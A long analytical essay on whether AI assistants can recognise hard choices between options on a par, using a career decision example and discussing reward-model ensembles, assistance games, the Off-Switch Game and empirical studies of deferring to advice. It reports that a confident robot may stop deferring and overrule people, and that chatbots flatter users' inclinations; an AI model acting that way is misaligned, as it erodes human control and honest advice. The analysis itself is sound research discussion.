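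Parity also limits what a machine can learn by watching someone. On the utility model, a diner who picks the pie must think it at least as good as the sorbet. If the two can be on a par, her choice doesn't show that. Likewise, an assistant that saw Dana apply to law school first couldn't conclude that she ranks law at least as high as design. Goodman also cites psychologists who find that people often form a preference while choosing, in which case Dana may not have one for the assistant to discover.

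Goodman's main example concerns the design of AI itself. An engineer who wants a hiring algorithm to treat men and women fairly can pick from more than twenty definitions of fairness, and researchers have shown that three plausible fairness conditions generally can't all hold at once. Goodman thinks some of these definitions are on a par, so a person has to commit to one before anyone can write the program. He concludes that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve" some choices.

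The argument for "cannot" shows that a system with a single objective function can't represent parity. It doesn't rule out a system with several objective functions, or one that recognises a hard choice without resolving it. The argument for "should not" is that people decide who they are by making these choices, and it would hold even if engineers found an alternative to a single objective function.

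### A machine that asks

Chang agrees with Goodman about current systems but thinks designers can fix them. Some systems already keep a human "in the loop". Some weapons need an operator to launch them, others let an operator abort a strike, and some algorithms that are unsure of their reward function watch what people do. In Chang's version, the machine stops and asks because the options are on a par. It would have a reason to ask Dana about her career even if it had complete information and the situation posed no danger.

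A good prediction of Dana's answer would not be an adequate substitute for her giving it. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang said that a machine can predict how someone would commit, but that its values will diverge from that person's if they never actually commit. Suppose an assistant predicts that Dana will commit to design and accepts the studio's offer. It then treats her as someone who has put design first, and picks her courses, contacts and reading to match. If Dana is only going along with this, the assistant is basing those choices on a commitment she hasn't made.

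In the same talk, Chang criticised designers for replacing values with things that are easier to measure, such as how closely an applicant's CV resembles those of current staff. The career app's definition of success has this fault. An app that recognised parity but measured both careers by income would still compare the wrong things.

Chang's Parity Model project is trying to build such systems, with a grant from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, the roboticist Nick Hawes co-leads the grant, and the team includes the logician Kit Fine and a researcher from DeepMind. One part of the project is a recruitment system that flags hard choices between candidates. The hiring committee then says which values matter most, and its answer both settles the appointment and changes the algorithm. Another part is a prototype app for people like Dana that uses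 language models. When the user enters a choice, the app assesses whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and draws out commitments that could resolve it. The project was to last a year and use simplified "toy" models. Oxford's account describes its aims but includes no test results.

The recruitment design doesn't fit Dana's case well. A committee that favours reliability in one appointment may well want the system to keep that preference for the next. But if Dana commits to design this year, an assistant shouldn't assume that creativity comes first when she later chooses between a better studio and living near her mother. On Chang's own account, commitments don't bind, so a stored one can be out of date within a week. The app also has to go through the values in some order, and a user who would rather wait might feel pressed to commit when prompted on the next screen.

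Chang told Cherwell that rebuilding AI in this way will be expensive but necessary. She argued that if engineers had built models that could rate one option better or worse than another but never equal, we would obviously change them. The analogy to models that leave out parity is fair if parity exists. People who think hard choices are cases of ignorance will see less reason to add parity as a fourth relation, though they could still want a machine that can recognise when to ask.

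### Lisbon or Barcelona

In a paper presented at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang looks more closely at why existing methods fail. He calls two options incommensurable when a person prefers neither but isn't indifferent between them. His example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Chang instead uses the word for values that lack a common unit. Wang's sense is closer to her idea of parity, but it covers other cases too and doesn't assume her theory of the will.

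The most common method is a weighted sum. The machine scores each city for cost and architecture, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Self-driving cars choose a path in much the same way, using one formula that combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and Wang says no one claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment about risk. A weighted sum can't identify the holiday as a hard choice, because each city's total is always higher than, lower than or equal to any other's.

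Pareto optimisation avoids weights. It discards an option only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Lisbon and Barcelona both survive, but so do many pairs that nobody finds hard to choose between. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where both options survive because only one includes cake. Both options also survive when a shopper is equally happy with three apples and four oranges or with one apple and seven oranges. So the method can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one or from a tie. It can still narrow the options. In one study of donated livers, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, showed which ones traded deaths against regional fairness most efficiently, and left the final choice to policymakers.

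Entropy measures how evenly a system spreads its probabilities. It is high if the system gives each city a 50% chance and lower if it gives one city 90%. But a system can split its probabilities evenly because it lacks a fact, such as which of two trains is faster, or because the options are tied. Entropy can also be low when the choice is hard, as Yudkowsky's spread can be low while Dana is still torn.

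Wang describes three problems that result. The blockage problem is that designers want a machine to respect several values that can't be weighed exactly against each other. Even if every ethicist agreed that a range of weightings was acceptable, the machine would still need a specific one. The untrustworthiness problem is that we may think something is wrong with a machine that never finds anything hard, as we would with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. This seems the weakest of the three, since a developer could train a machine to sound troubled. The unreliability problem is that the same choice in training data can have different explanations. A person who books a trip to Lisbon may already prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have deliberated until she came to prefer it.

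### What a language model can notice

The assistant Dana talks to is probably a language model, and Wang treats language models separately. When asked about the two cities, a good one can describe the choice as hard and explain what each city offers. Wang doesn't count this as choosing, because the model is predicting words and role-playing someone with a decision to make. It isn't trying to save money or see the buildings. Researchers have tested how language models handle dilemmas and gambles, but Wang finds that none of these studies distinguishes incommensurability from a tie or from uncertainty.

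He accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find hard, but doubts that it would work in practice. Few people distinguish "neither is better" from "I don't know" or "I don't mind". Experts could label the examples, but there are few experts, and they wouldn't represent everyone else.

These doubts matter less when the machine is going to hand the choice back. Dana's assistant only has to notice that she finds the choice hard, even if it doesn't find it hard itself, and it can ask her. Without using the word "incommensurable", it could ask whether slightly better pay at the studio would settle the matter. If she says no, the careers probably aren't tied, though she may still be missing a fact that would decide it. And a language model with access to her email can still send the letter that turns down the studio, even if it isn't really choosing anything.

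Wang complains that Goodman and Chang overlook such differences between systems. Goodman wrote before ChatGPT and discusses only two kinds of machine learning, while Chang doesn't say whether she means chatbots or systems that act. Wang also objects that machines don't respond to reasons, so a theory about human reasons is a poor standard for them. Finally, he says that neither writer offers a constructive proposal, which is a little unfair to Chang, whose team is building prototypes.

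His most interesting objection is that nobody asked older software to recognise hard choices, so demanding this of AI looks like a double standard. A good answer for self-defining choices is that they belong to the person. An assistant that accepts a law school place for Dana is making her choice for her, whereas a bank whose program refuses someone a mortgage is deciding what to do with its own money, even though the refusal affects that person's life a great deal.

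### Several weightings at once

Wang suggests using many weighted sums instead of one. He starts from the view of the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. They compare an ambivalent person to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Wang's machine would contain an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights, and it would prefer an option only when every model ranked it higher. He hasn't tested the idea.

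Suppose Dana cares about security and creativity, and scores each career out of ten. Law gets 8 for security and 3 for creativity, and design gets 4 and 8. If *w* is the weight on security and 1 − *w* the weight on creativity, the totals are:

- Law: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
- Design: 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*

Law wins only if 9*w* is greater than 5, which means a weight above about 0.56. If Dana could reasonably put the weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, an ensemble of four models gives these totals:

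| Weight on security | Design (4, 8) | Law (8, 3) | Law with security raised (8.5, 3) | Law transformed (9, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 8.0 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.85 | 8.4 |

With the original scores, two models rank design higher and two rank law higher, so the machine ranks neither career above the other. Raising law's security to 8.5 doesn't change the split, which is the right result because a small improvement shouldn't settle a hard choice. But if Dana found a kind of legal work that scored 9 and 7, every model would rank law higher. The ensemble can therefore distinguish this easy trade-off from a hard one, whereas Pareto optimisation would still list both careers because design keeps its one-point lead on creativity.

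The model's boundary between hard and easy choices is suspiciously sharp. If law's security score stays at 8 while its creativity score rises, the choice is hard when creativity is 5.3 and easy when it is 5.4. Broome's complaint about exact boundaries applies here, since Dana could hardly tell 5.3 from 5.4. A designer could soften this boundary by having the machine ask the person whenever agreement is narrow.

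The more serious difficulty is that someone has to decide which weights to include. The machine would report that law is clearly better with a range from 0.6 to 0.7, and that design is clearly better with a range from 0.4 to 0.5. With a range from 0 to 1, it would classify nearly every trade-off as hard. So the choice of range is a value judgment about how much security a sensible person may give up for creative work. If the app's designer leaves out low weights on security, the app excludes the priorities of some artists before Dana opens it. The scores have a similar problem, since Dana may rate law 3 for creativity only because nobody has shown her a clever legal argument.

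The ensemble also leaves the philosophical dispute open, because the machine's calculations would be the same under three different readings. Chang could read the split as a sign of parity, Broome could treat each weight as one sharpening of "better career", and an epistemicist could say that one weight is correct and nobody knows which. Wang rejects the epistemicist reading.

A split among the models also doesn't show that a choice is self-defining. They could split just as easily over a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, and Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine for a holiday. Agreement among the models doesn't entitle the machine to choose, just as near-certainty didn't entitle it to accept a marriage proposal for Dana. An assistant would have to consider separately what the choice means to the person and how many later decisions depend on it.

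### Learning from people who can't say which is better

A designer who didn't want to set the range alone could try to learn it from people. Developers already train language models by showing people two answers, asking which is better, and building a reward model from their choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that this goes wrong when people have to choose between options they can't compare.

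In one model, a person has two utility functions and, when forced to answer, combines them with a weight that varies a little each time. Suppose Dana's weight on security hovers around 0.55. On Monday it is 0.5 and she picks design, and on Thursday it is 0.6 and she picks law. She has made no mistake, but a machine that assumes she has one fixed utility function will treat her choices as contradictory. The apparent error is largest where the two utility functions favour opposite choices, which is where Dana is most torn.

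*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people say that two options are incomparable, as well as that one is better than, worse than or equivalent to the other. It treats "incomparable" answers as information about where a person's goals conflict, whereas a common practice is to discard them.

The model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. For Dana's original careers, the law score minus the design score is 4 for security and −5 for creativity. The score for "law is better" is half the sum of these differences, and the score for "design is better" is the negative of that. "Equivalent" has a constant score. The score for "incomparable" rises as the two differences move further apart, at a rate called conflict sensitivity. With the sensitivity at 0.25, the score for "equivalent"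 at 1 and the starting score for "incomparable" at 0, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of about 50% for Dana's original careers. For the transformed legal job, "law is better" is the most likely answer, at about 56%. If the sensitivity were 1, "incomparable" would get 87% even for that easier comparison.

The sensitivity therefore plays much the same role as the range of weights, except that the machine can estimate it from people's replies. This is an advantage, but it makes learning harder. With ordinary comparisons, the measure of how badly a model fits the data can be shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill reaches the best answer. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases can guarantee that shape. The designer also has to know how many goals people have in mind. Drago and colleagues also set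 aside people who answer "incomparable" because the question was unclear or they knew too little. Real users will often answer for those reasons, and Wang doubts that they can tell these cases from true incomparability.

Another approach is to stop relying on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences miss much of what people mean by their values, and Wang reports that the paper proposes aligning AI with norms suited to the system's role. He replies that such norms can conflict in the same way. A good careers adviser should protect clients from poverty and also take their ambitions seriously, and for Dana those two duties may favour different offers.

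### Two reasons to ask

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an older formal account of why a machine should ask, one that doesn't rely on parity. It describes what people now call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In the paper's example, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The reward is *θ* for each paperclip and 1 − *θ* for each staple, where *θ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The human can make only two items, but by making two paperclips she tells the robot something about *θ*.

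The formula looks like the one for Dana's careers, but the weight means something different. Here *θ* has one true value, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Dana doesn't have a true weight that she is keeping from her assistant. More recent work often also assumes that the human knows the objective, as in the games studied in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), where the robot at first doesn't know it.

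*The Off-Switch Game*, a companion paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), shows why such a robot would accept human control. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human stop it. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to send Dana's acceptance to the law school. It estimates a 60% chance that sending it would leave her 10 points better off and a 40% chance that it would leave her 10 points worse off. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If Dana knows which case she is in, she will approve the letter in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so asking her has an expected value of 6, which is 4 points more than acting at once.

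The gain from asking shrinks as the assistant learns more. When it is 90% sure the letter is good, acting is worth 8 and asking is worth 9, so asking gains 1 point. At 99% the gain is a tenth of a point, and at certainty it is zero. If Dana also gives the wrong answer one time in ten, then at 99% asking is worth about 8.9 and acting 9.8, so the assistant does better by not asking. The paper describes this as reasonable in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

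Benavoli and colleagues add that if asking carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never asks. Taken with their point about forced choices, this is worrying for Dana, because a machine that treats her ambivalence as error and is confident about her "true" utility has a reason to overrule her on the question she most needs to decide for herself.

Goodman objects to the whole approach because what a person values depends partly on reasons she creates by committing, and her past behaviour can't reveal these. This suggests another reason for the machine to ask Dana, which is to let her decide rather than to find out something she already knows. If law and design are on a par, she hasn't yet made the commitment that would settle the matter, so more data doesn't weaken this reason.

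Benavoli and colleagues have a formal result close to this. In their model, the human has two utilities and can say that options are incomparable. If she is rational, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning that no other move is clearly better, even if the robot is certain of both utilities. However, acting at once may not be dominated either, so the result permits the robot to ask Dana but doesn't require it to. The result also fails for a person who makes mistakes. And the human in their model keeps things as they are unless the robot's proposal is better. Dana would therefore turn down each offer in turn because it isn't better than waiting, and end up with neither career.

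### A rule for handing the choice back

These pieces suggest a simple rule. Let *A* be the value of Dana's making the choice herself, *M* the expected loss from the machine's mistakes if it acts, *H* the expected loss from her mistakes if she decides, and *C* the cost of asking, including delay. The assistant should hand the choice back when

*A* + *M* > *C* + *H*

In a standard assistance game, *A* is zero, so the machine asks only to avoid its own errors and stops asking once *M* is low enough. When two careers are on a par, neither choice is a mistake, so *M* and *H* drop out and the rule becomes *A* > *C*. If deciding for herself is worth 20 points to Dana and a week's delay loses her 5, the assistant should wait, however well it can predict her choice. When the choice is which toaster to buy, *A* is close to zero and the assistant can just order one. The rule needs care with repeated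 choices, such as the father's evenings. The value of *A* for one evening may be too small to justify a question, but the total over six years would easily justify asking once.

An assistant can often reduce *C* by keeping both offers open while Dana thinks. If the deadline passes while it waits, she will have only one offer left.

In other settings *C* is very large. Wang points out that a self-driving car may face many hard choices on one trip, and that passing them all to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and endanger people. He says much the same about automated trading and some medical and military systems, and would focus on choices that are neither frequent nor urgent. Dana's choice of career is plainly one of these. Chang's proposal seems to require deferral for every hard choice. Wang's point is a good reason not to require that, but it hardly affects a rule limited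 to self-defining choices.

When asking is impractical, the machine can pick at random or try to resolve the choice. Wang thinks current AI can't resolve it, and calls this the Resolution Problem. In his sense, an agent resolves a hard choice when it starts with no preference, forms one by deliberating, and is changed by doing so, as Sartre's student would be if he reasoned his way to joining the Free French. People can rethink their goals in this way. Some programs can adjust their own reward models, but only within a framework that humans designed for human purposes.

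He is unsure whether anyone should try to build a machine that could do it. Such a machine might be easier to hold accountable than one that tosses a coin, if machines can be accountable at all. But it would have to change its own goals, perhaps into ones we wouldn't want, and it would be harder to understand. The question makes little practical difference to Dana, because if her assistant deliberated for a week and came to sincerely prefer design, the assistant would have changed but she would still have to choose between her two offers.

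The rule's own weakness is that it is another weighted sum. It puts the value of running one's own life on the same scale as a week's delay, and those may be no easier to compare than security and creativity. Psychologists have measured some of the benefits and burdens of deciding, but a designer can't get Dana's *A* from their averages. The designer could try a range of values, as in the ensemble, and let the assistant go ahead only if the rule favoured it at every value. That would work for toasters and for careers, but for decisions in between, the assistant would often be unsure whether to ask, and asking Dana whether she wants to be asked burdens her about as much as asking her. It would be simpler for her to say in advance which decisions she wants back, and for the assistant to check with her before any other step that would be hard to undo.

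## Studies of human choosers: the value of deciding for oneself and the cost of being left to decide

An assistant that follows the rule for handing choices back must place some value on people deciding for themselves. Economists have tried to measure that value, mostly with small sums of money. Other researchers have followed people through real decisions about jobs and relationships, and their results give less support to the idea that people always do best when left to decide alone.

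### What people pay for control

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose between betting that they would answer one quiz question correctly and betting that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Participants who cared only about money would have chosen the bet they thought more likely to win. By their own estimates, that meant betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of her expected earnings from the bets to control the outcome herself.

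People might bet on themselves just because they are overconfident, so the experimenters asked for estimates first (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012, working paper). Each participant looked at every question for 15 seconds and estimated, as a percentage, her own or her partner's chance of answering it correctly. She learned about the $20 bets only afterwards, and she saw her estimates on the screen as she chose. If she had given herself 50% and her partner 55%, betting on herself was worth $10 on average and betting on her partner $11, so by betting on herself she would be paying $1, or about 9%, for control. An overconfident participant would already have given herself too high an estimate, so her bet on herself wouldn't count as paying for control.

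People bet on themselves more often than they would have if they had judged their chances accurately and sought only to maximise their money. According to the working paper, overconfidence explained about two thirds of these extra bets, and the wish for control explained the rest. Some participants also learned how well their partner had done on an earlier quiz and how hard others had found the question. This information made little difference to the premium, so people weren't simply avoiding a bet on a stranger.

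Participants varied a lot around the average. The most common premium was zero, more than a quarter of participants paid something for control, and a few paid to avoid relying on themselves. Most participants were students at one American university, but even in this narrow group, an assistant that assumed everyone wanted control would have been wrong about many people.

The experiment also measured something slightly different from what Dana might lose. A participant chose the bet whether she backed herself or her partner, so she was paying to have her money depend on her own performance. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) is closer to Dana's case because it studied the right to decide itself. A later article, *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, cites both experiments as evidence that people keep control even when it costs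 them money, and suggests that they want to author what happens to them.

The same article describes a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people wouldn't use algorithms that predicted much better than they did unless they could slightly influence the result. This is useful for getting people to accept good forecasts, but it's a little worrying for Dana, because an assistant could choose law for her, let her pick between two start dates, and leave her feeling that she had been in charge.

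In these experiments, some people pay for control even when, by their own estimate, it makes them worse off. Their desire to choose therefore can't come only from expecting to choose better. But a designer can't use these results to estimate how much Dana's choice is worth to her. A career can shape who someone becomes and a $20 bet doesn't, so the premium might be far larger for a career. It might also be smaller as a percentage, since a tenth of a lifetime's earnings is a lot to pay.

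### Cyclists who refuse a motor

*Man Versus Machine*, by Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni, found in six studies covering a range of products that people who strongly identify with an activity can resist automated versions of it, even though automation often has obvious benefits. For example, someone who loves fishing may not want a machine that catches the fish.

The keenest people don't always reject machines, though. The fifth study, described in RSM Discovery (2019), a business school's research magazine, asked 200 Americans about electric bicycles. People who saw themselves as serious cyclists were fine with a motor when the researchers described the bike as being for commuting rather than sport. Another of the studies ruled out the explanation that people rejected automation because it worked less well than doing the job by hand.

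The two cases differ only in whether the cyclist is trying to get to work or to be a cyclist, since the bicycle saves the same pedalling in both. A similar difference applies to Dana's applications. She would probably be glad to have an assistant fill in her address and chase her references, since being good at forms is not part of who she wants to be. Writing the statement about why she wants to be a lawyer may be different, because she could discover while writing it that she doesn't want to be one.

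People also differ in which activities they treat as a means to an end. A man whose life revolves around his choir may see work mainly as a way to support that life, and he might happily let software find him a job. An assistant can't tell this from the word "career" and would have to learn it from him.

These studies are about doing things, and most of them concern products. They support the idea that people value some activities as expressions of who they are, but they don't show that deciding is one of those activities. Someone could insist on pedalling up every hill and still let an app choose the hill. Extending the idea to deciding seems reasonable for Dana, who might well want to have chosen design and not just to do it. The sixth study gives a reason to be cautious about measuring the value of deciding by asking whether people are happy with a product. In it, 402 business students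 in the Netherlands answered questions about an automated cooking machine, to test whether letting people take credit for the work would change their attitude to the machine. If credit is enough to win people over, a company could let them take credit while still making the decision for them.

### Letting a coin decide

In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt set up a website for people who couldn't make up their minds. Visitors picked a question such as "Should I quit my job?", answered a short survey, and watched a simulated coin toss. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports on 22,511 tosses. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later, and also surveyed a friend or relative if they had named one.

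A surprising number of people followed the coin toss. On small matters such as dieting, more than 67% reported two months later that they had followed it, when 50% would be expected by chance. On questions that outside raters judged important, 56% did. Getting heads raised the share of people who made an important change by about 11 percentage points, so the toss decided the matter for roughly one person in nine.

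To find out whether the changes did people any good, Levitt compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails. The coin split them by luck, whereas those who quit and those who stayed differed in age, income and much else. On important questions, his estimates imply that the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale at six months. Only about 11% of that group had changed because of the coin, so if the coin affected happiness only through the change, the change must have raised their happiness by about 0.24 ÷ 0.11, or a little over 2 points. At two months he found no clear effect on happiness, although people who had made a change because of the coin were already more likely to think they had decided correctly.

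| Question | Tosses | Effect of a change on happiness at six months | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important questions | 8,026 | +2.2 | +0.9 to +3.4 |
| Quit my job | 2,186 | +5.2 | +0.7 to +9.7 |
| Break up | 1,686 | +2.7 | +0.2 to +5.2 |
| Go back to school | 1,203 | 0.0 | −2.5 to +2.5 |

The estimate for quitting a job is too large to take literally, since few people can become five points happier on a ten-point scale. The ranges are wide because the coin changed so few people's decisions. Still, the overall result favors making a change. People who were truly on the margin should have done about equally well either way, so Levitt concludes that people facing important decisions may be too cautious.

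This finding is a difficulty for anyone who thinks an adviser should leave every such choice alone. If people who struggle over leaving a job would on average be happier leaving, an adviser who knew this and said nothing would be withholding useful information. The finding is also some evidence against the idea that struggling always means the options are on a par, at least if we measure the options by happiness. A defender of parity can reply that happiness six months later is one consideration among several, and that a person may reasonably stay in a marriage for reasons other than her own happiness.

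Levitt left choices like Dana's out of this analysis, keeping only questions that set a change against the status quo. People also tossed coins over which subject to study (959 times) and which college to attend (656 times), but he excluded these because one person's college A has nothing in common with another's. Dana is choosing between two new lives, so she can't use "make the change" to decide between them. The result would apply better if she had been a lawyer for ten years and was wondering whether to leave.

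The participants were also unusual. Most came through media connected with *Freakonomics*, the economics franchise Levitt co-created, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. They were having trouble deciding and liked the idea of a coin toss. Levitt says all this probably makes the coin look more influential than it would be with other people. Those who had obeyed the coin were also somewhat more likely to answer his surveys. He estimates that this accounts for about a fifth of the coin's measured influence on important decisions at two months and 25% to 30% at six. His conclusion about happiness would be in more trouble if happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply. He found no sign of this, but he could check only for participants whose friends had also filled in a survey.

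Another possible difficulty is that heads and tails didn't settle the question equally. People who quit their jobs no longer had to decide, but people told to stay were only asked to do so for two months and may have kept worrying about the choice. Part of the benefit of changing could therefore be the relief of having decided.

A coin is an unusual adviser because it sends half the people each way and has no stake in what they choose. Most of the people who used it went against the toss or would have done the same thing anyway. An AI that recommended careers to as many people might send nearly all of them toward law, and its reasons would be harder to dismiss than a coin toss.

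### Following a chatbot's advice

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Each person talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

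People followed career advice less often than health advice (about 65% against 73%). But they didn't become noticeably more careful as the stakes rose. More than 60% reported following advice even when the researchers' software rated it high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. The overall rate rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the chatbot had personal details that participants had given beforehand.

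The advice did little to improve how people felt. Straight after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported larger gains than people who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobbies group, so this may only show that people who are ready to act also tend to feel better.

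The trial can't show that people should have been left to decide for themselves, because nobody in the control group was working through a problem alone. To compare advice with deferral, the researchers would have needed a group who discussed their problem with a chatbot that declined to advise, and then made up their own minds. Three weeks is also too short to judge a career choice. If Dana took a chatbot's advice and enrolled in law school, she would have only just started by then.

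The 75.6% figure should be treated with caution too, because it is self-reported. Nearly 60% of the hobbies group also reported following the chatbot's advice, which suggests that people readily say they did. Some people may have "followed" advice to do what they already meant to do.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study with real money at stake, gives a further reason for doubt. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another person and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due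 to chance. So people can admire advice without acting on it, although the evidence for no effect at all is fairly weak, and deciding on a donation in a few minutes is very different from choosing a career.

The chatbots in that study affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. That would help to explain how people could rate the advice so highly and yet do much the same as people who had none. For Dana, it means that people may often follow a machine's advice because it tells them what they want to hear, so a high rate of advice-following doesn't by itself prove that the machine is running their lives. Such advice wouldn't help someone who wants two things.

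### What waiting costs, and who pays

When an assistant hands a choice back, the person may put it off. Two months after Levitt's coin tosses, about three quarters of those told to leave things alone had done so, but only half of those told to make a change had made it. People had also made fewer changes than they predicted, though they had caught up by six months. Such a delay is fine for someone thinking of leaving a job that will still be there in the summer, but the studio's offer to Dana expires in March, so waiting three months could decide the matter for her.

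Thinking about a problem can also be unpleasant, as the dip in well-being after the UK conversations suggests, and a machine can make it worse. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. In a pilot with 119 people, the researchers saw the model escalate the emotional content of some conversations, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent this. An assistant that declines to pick a career for Dana but prompts her to explore her feelings about the choice every evening could leave her more anxious than a blunt recommendation would.

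People left to decide for themselves can also suffer from a lack of good advice. Blumberg (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports a 2025 survey in which more than half of Americans said they had asked AI for financial advice, while about 40% had worked with a human adviser. These figures suggest that many people who have never paid a professional ask a chatbot, though asking for advice isn't the same as letting a machine decide. The advice seems worth having on the whole. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, research by Taha Choukhmane found that following it would bring people closer to the saving and spending that standard economic models recommend, although the AI adjusted poorly to sudden changes in income.

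Few people define themselves by their pension contributions, so the narrow version of the principle would still let an assistant give this advice. A broad version might treat every long-term financial decision as a choice about what kind of life to lead. The assistant would then withhold useful advice, and people with no other adviser would lose the most.

Giving everyone a recommendation wouldn't treat them equally either. Blumberg reports that prompts written by women, or by people who know less about finance, got recommendations that led to less wealth. So the people with the fewest alternatives to a chatbot may also get worse advice from it. If something similar happens with careers, a chatbot might suggest safer, less ambitious paths to a first-generation student than to a judge's son.

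Neither a bare refusal nor a confident verdict helps these people much. An assistant could instead tell Dana that the studio has extended deadlines before, work out her loan repayments on a junior lawyer's salary, and find people from her town who went into each profession. This takes time that a richer person's family might have given for free, but it doesn't require the assistant to prefer one career. It may still not be enough for someone who works two jobs and has ten minutes on a bus to think about her future, and she may sensibly prefer a decent recommendation to even excellent information.

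### A patient who cannot answer

Sometimes the person can't be asked to choose. Suppose the devout woman who refuses blood transfusions is unconscious after a car crash and has left no instructions. A doctor who knows nothing about her will probably give her blood. Bioethicists have discussed software, called a patient preference predictor, that would estimate what such a patient would choose if she could.

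A simple predictor would use the preferences of people of similar age and background. It would very likely be wrong about this woman, because most people her age would want the blood. A personalised predictor might identify her religion from her messages and predict her choice correctly. This is a strong argument for personalisation, and it gets stronger the more unusual the patient is.

The personalised version has its own problems. It needs access to a great deal of private writing, and it learns from what she said in the past. If she had begun to doubt her faith that spring and told nobody, its prediction would still reflect her old belief. If she had written about her doubts, it might give a 55% chance that she would refuse, which wouldn't help a surgeon much. Her husband might guess no better, but he has shared her life and would have to live with the result, so it isn't obvious that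 the more accurate guesser should decide.

Even a perfect prediction of what the patient would choose would not amount to her consent, but somebody has to decide while she can't. Dana is awake, so the assistant can ask her. She would come closest to the patient's position if she were on a flight and couldn't be reached on the last afternoon before an offer expired. If the assistant had tried and failed to get an extension, it might reasonably accept the place for her, provided she could withdraw later without losing much.

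### Choosing to hand the choice over

The woman could have signed a form in advance telling doctors to follow the predictor. Most people would then think that the doctors should follow it, and that relying on software was as much her own decision as refusing blood would have been. Likewise, if Dana tells an assistant to pick her career, she has chosen how to run her life.

Nobody can deliberate about everything, and what a person chooses not to think about is part of how she lives. The man who cares about his choir may be expressing his ideal very clearly when he lets software find him a job. Some people also seem to want relief from deciding, like the few who paid to avoid control in the quiz experiment. Levitt suggests that his participants may have turned to a coin partly because people regret their own decisions more than those a coin makes for them. It would be hard to argue that a rule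 forcing such people to choose respected them.

Some choices lose their point when someone else makes them. A person can't have a machine forgive her sister for her, or decide on her behalf that she is sorry. Whether choosing a career is like this depends on what she wants from it. If Dana wants to spend her days helping people in trouble, she can do that in law even if an assistant chose it for her. But if design attracts her partly because she would be taking the risk of choosing it herself, she loses that part of the appeal when an assistant chooses it for her.

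So the argument for delegation seems right about who may decide to delegate, but incomplete about what delegating can achieve. An assistant could ask Dana whether she would mind telling people in ten years that software had picked her career. If she says she wouldn't care, the assistant has much better grounds for going ahead. If she hesitates, she has learned something about the choice that she couldn't have learned from comparing salaries.

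People who hand over a choice may not firmly mean to accept the result. Everyone who used Levitt's site had asked a coin to decide, but on important questions many then did the opposite. They kept a veto without having to ask for one, because they still had to act on the result themselves. An assistant with access to Dana's email could resign from her job for her. To leave her the same veto, it would need to tell her its choice and let her send the email, or wait a few days before sending it.

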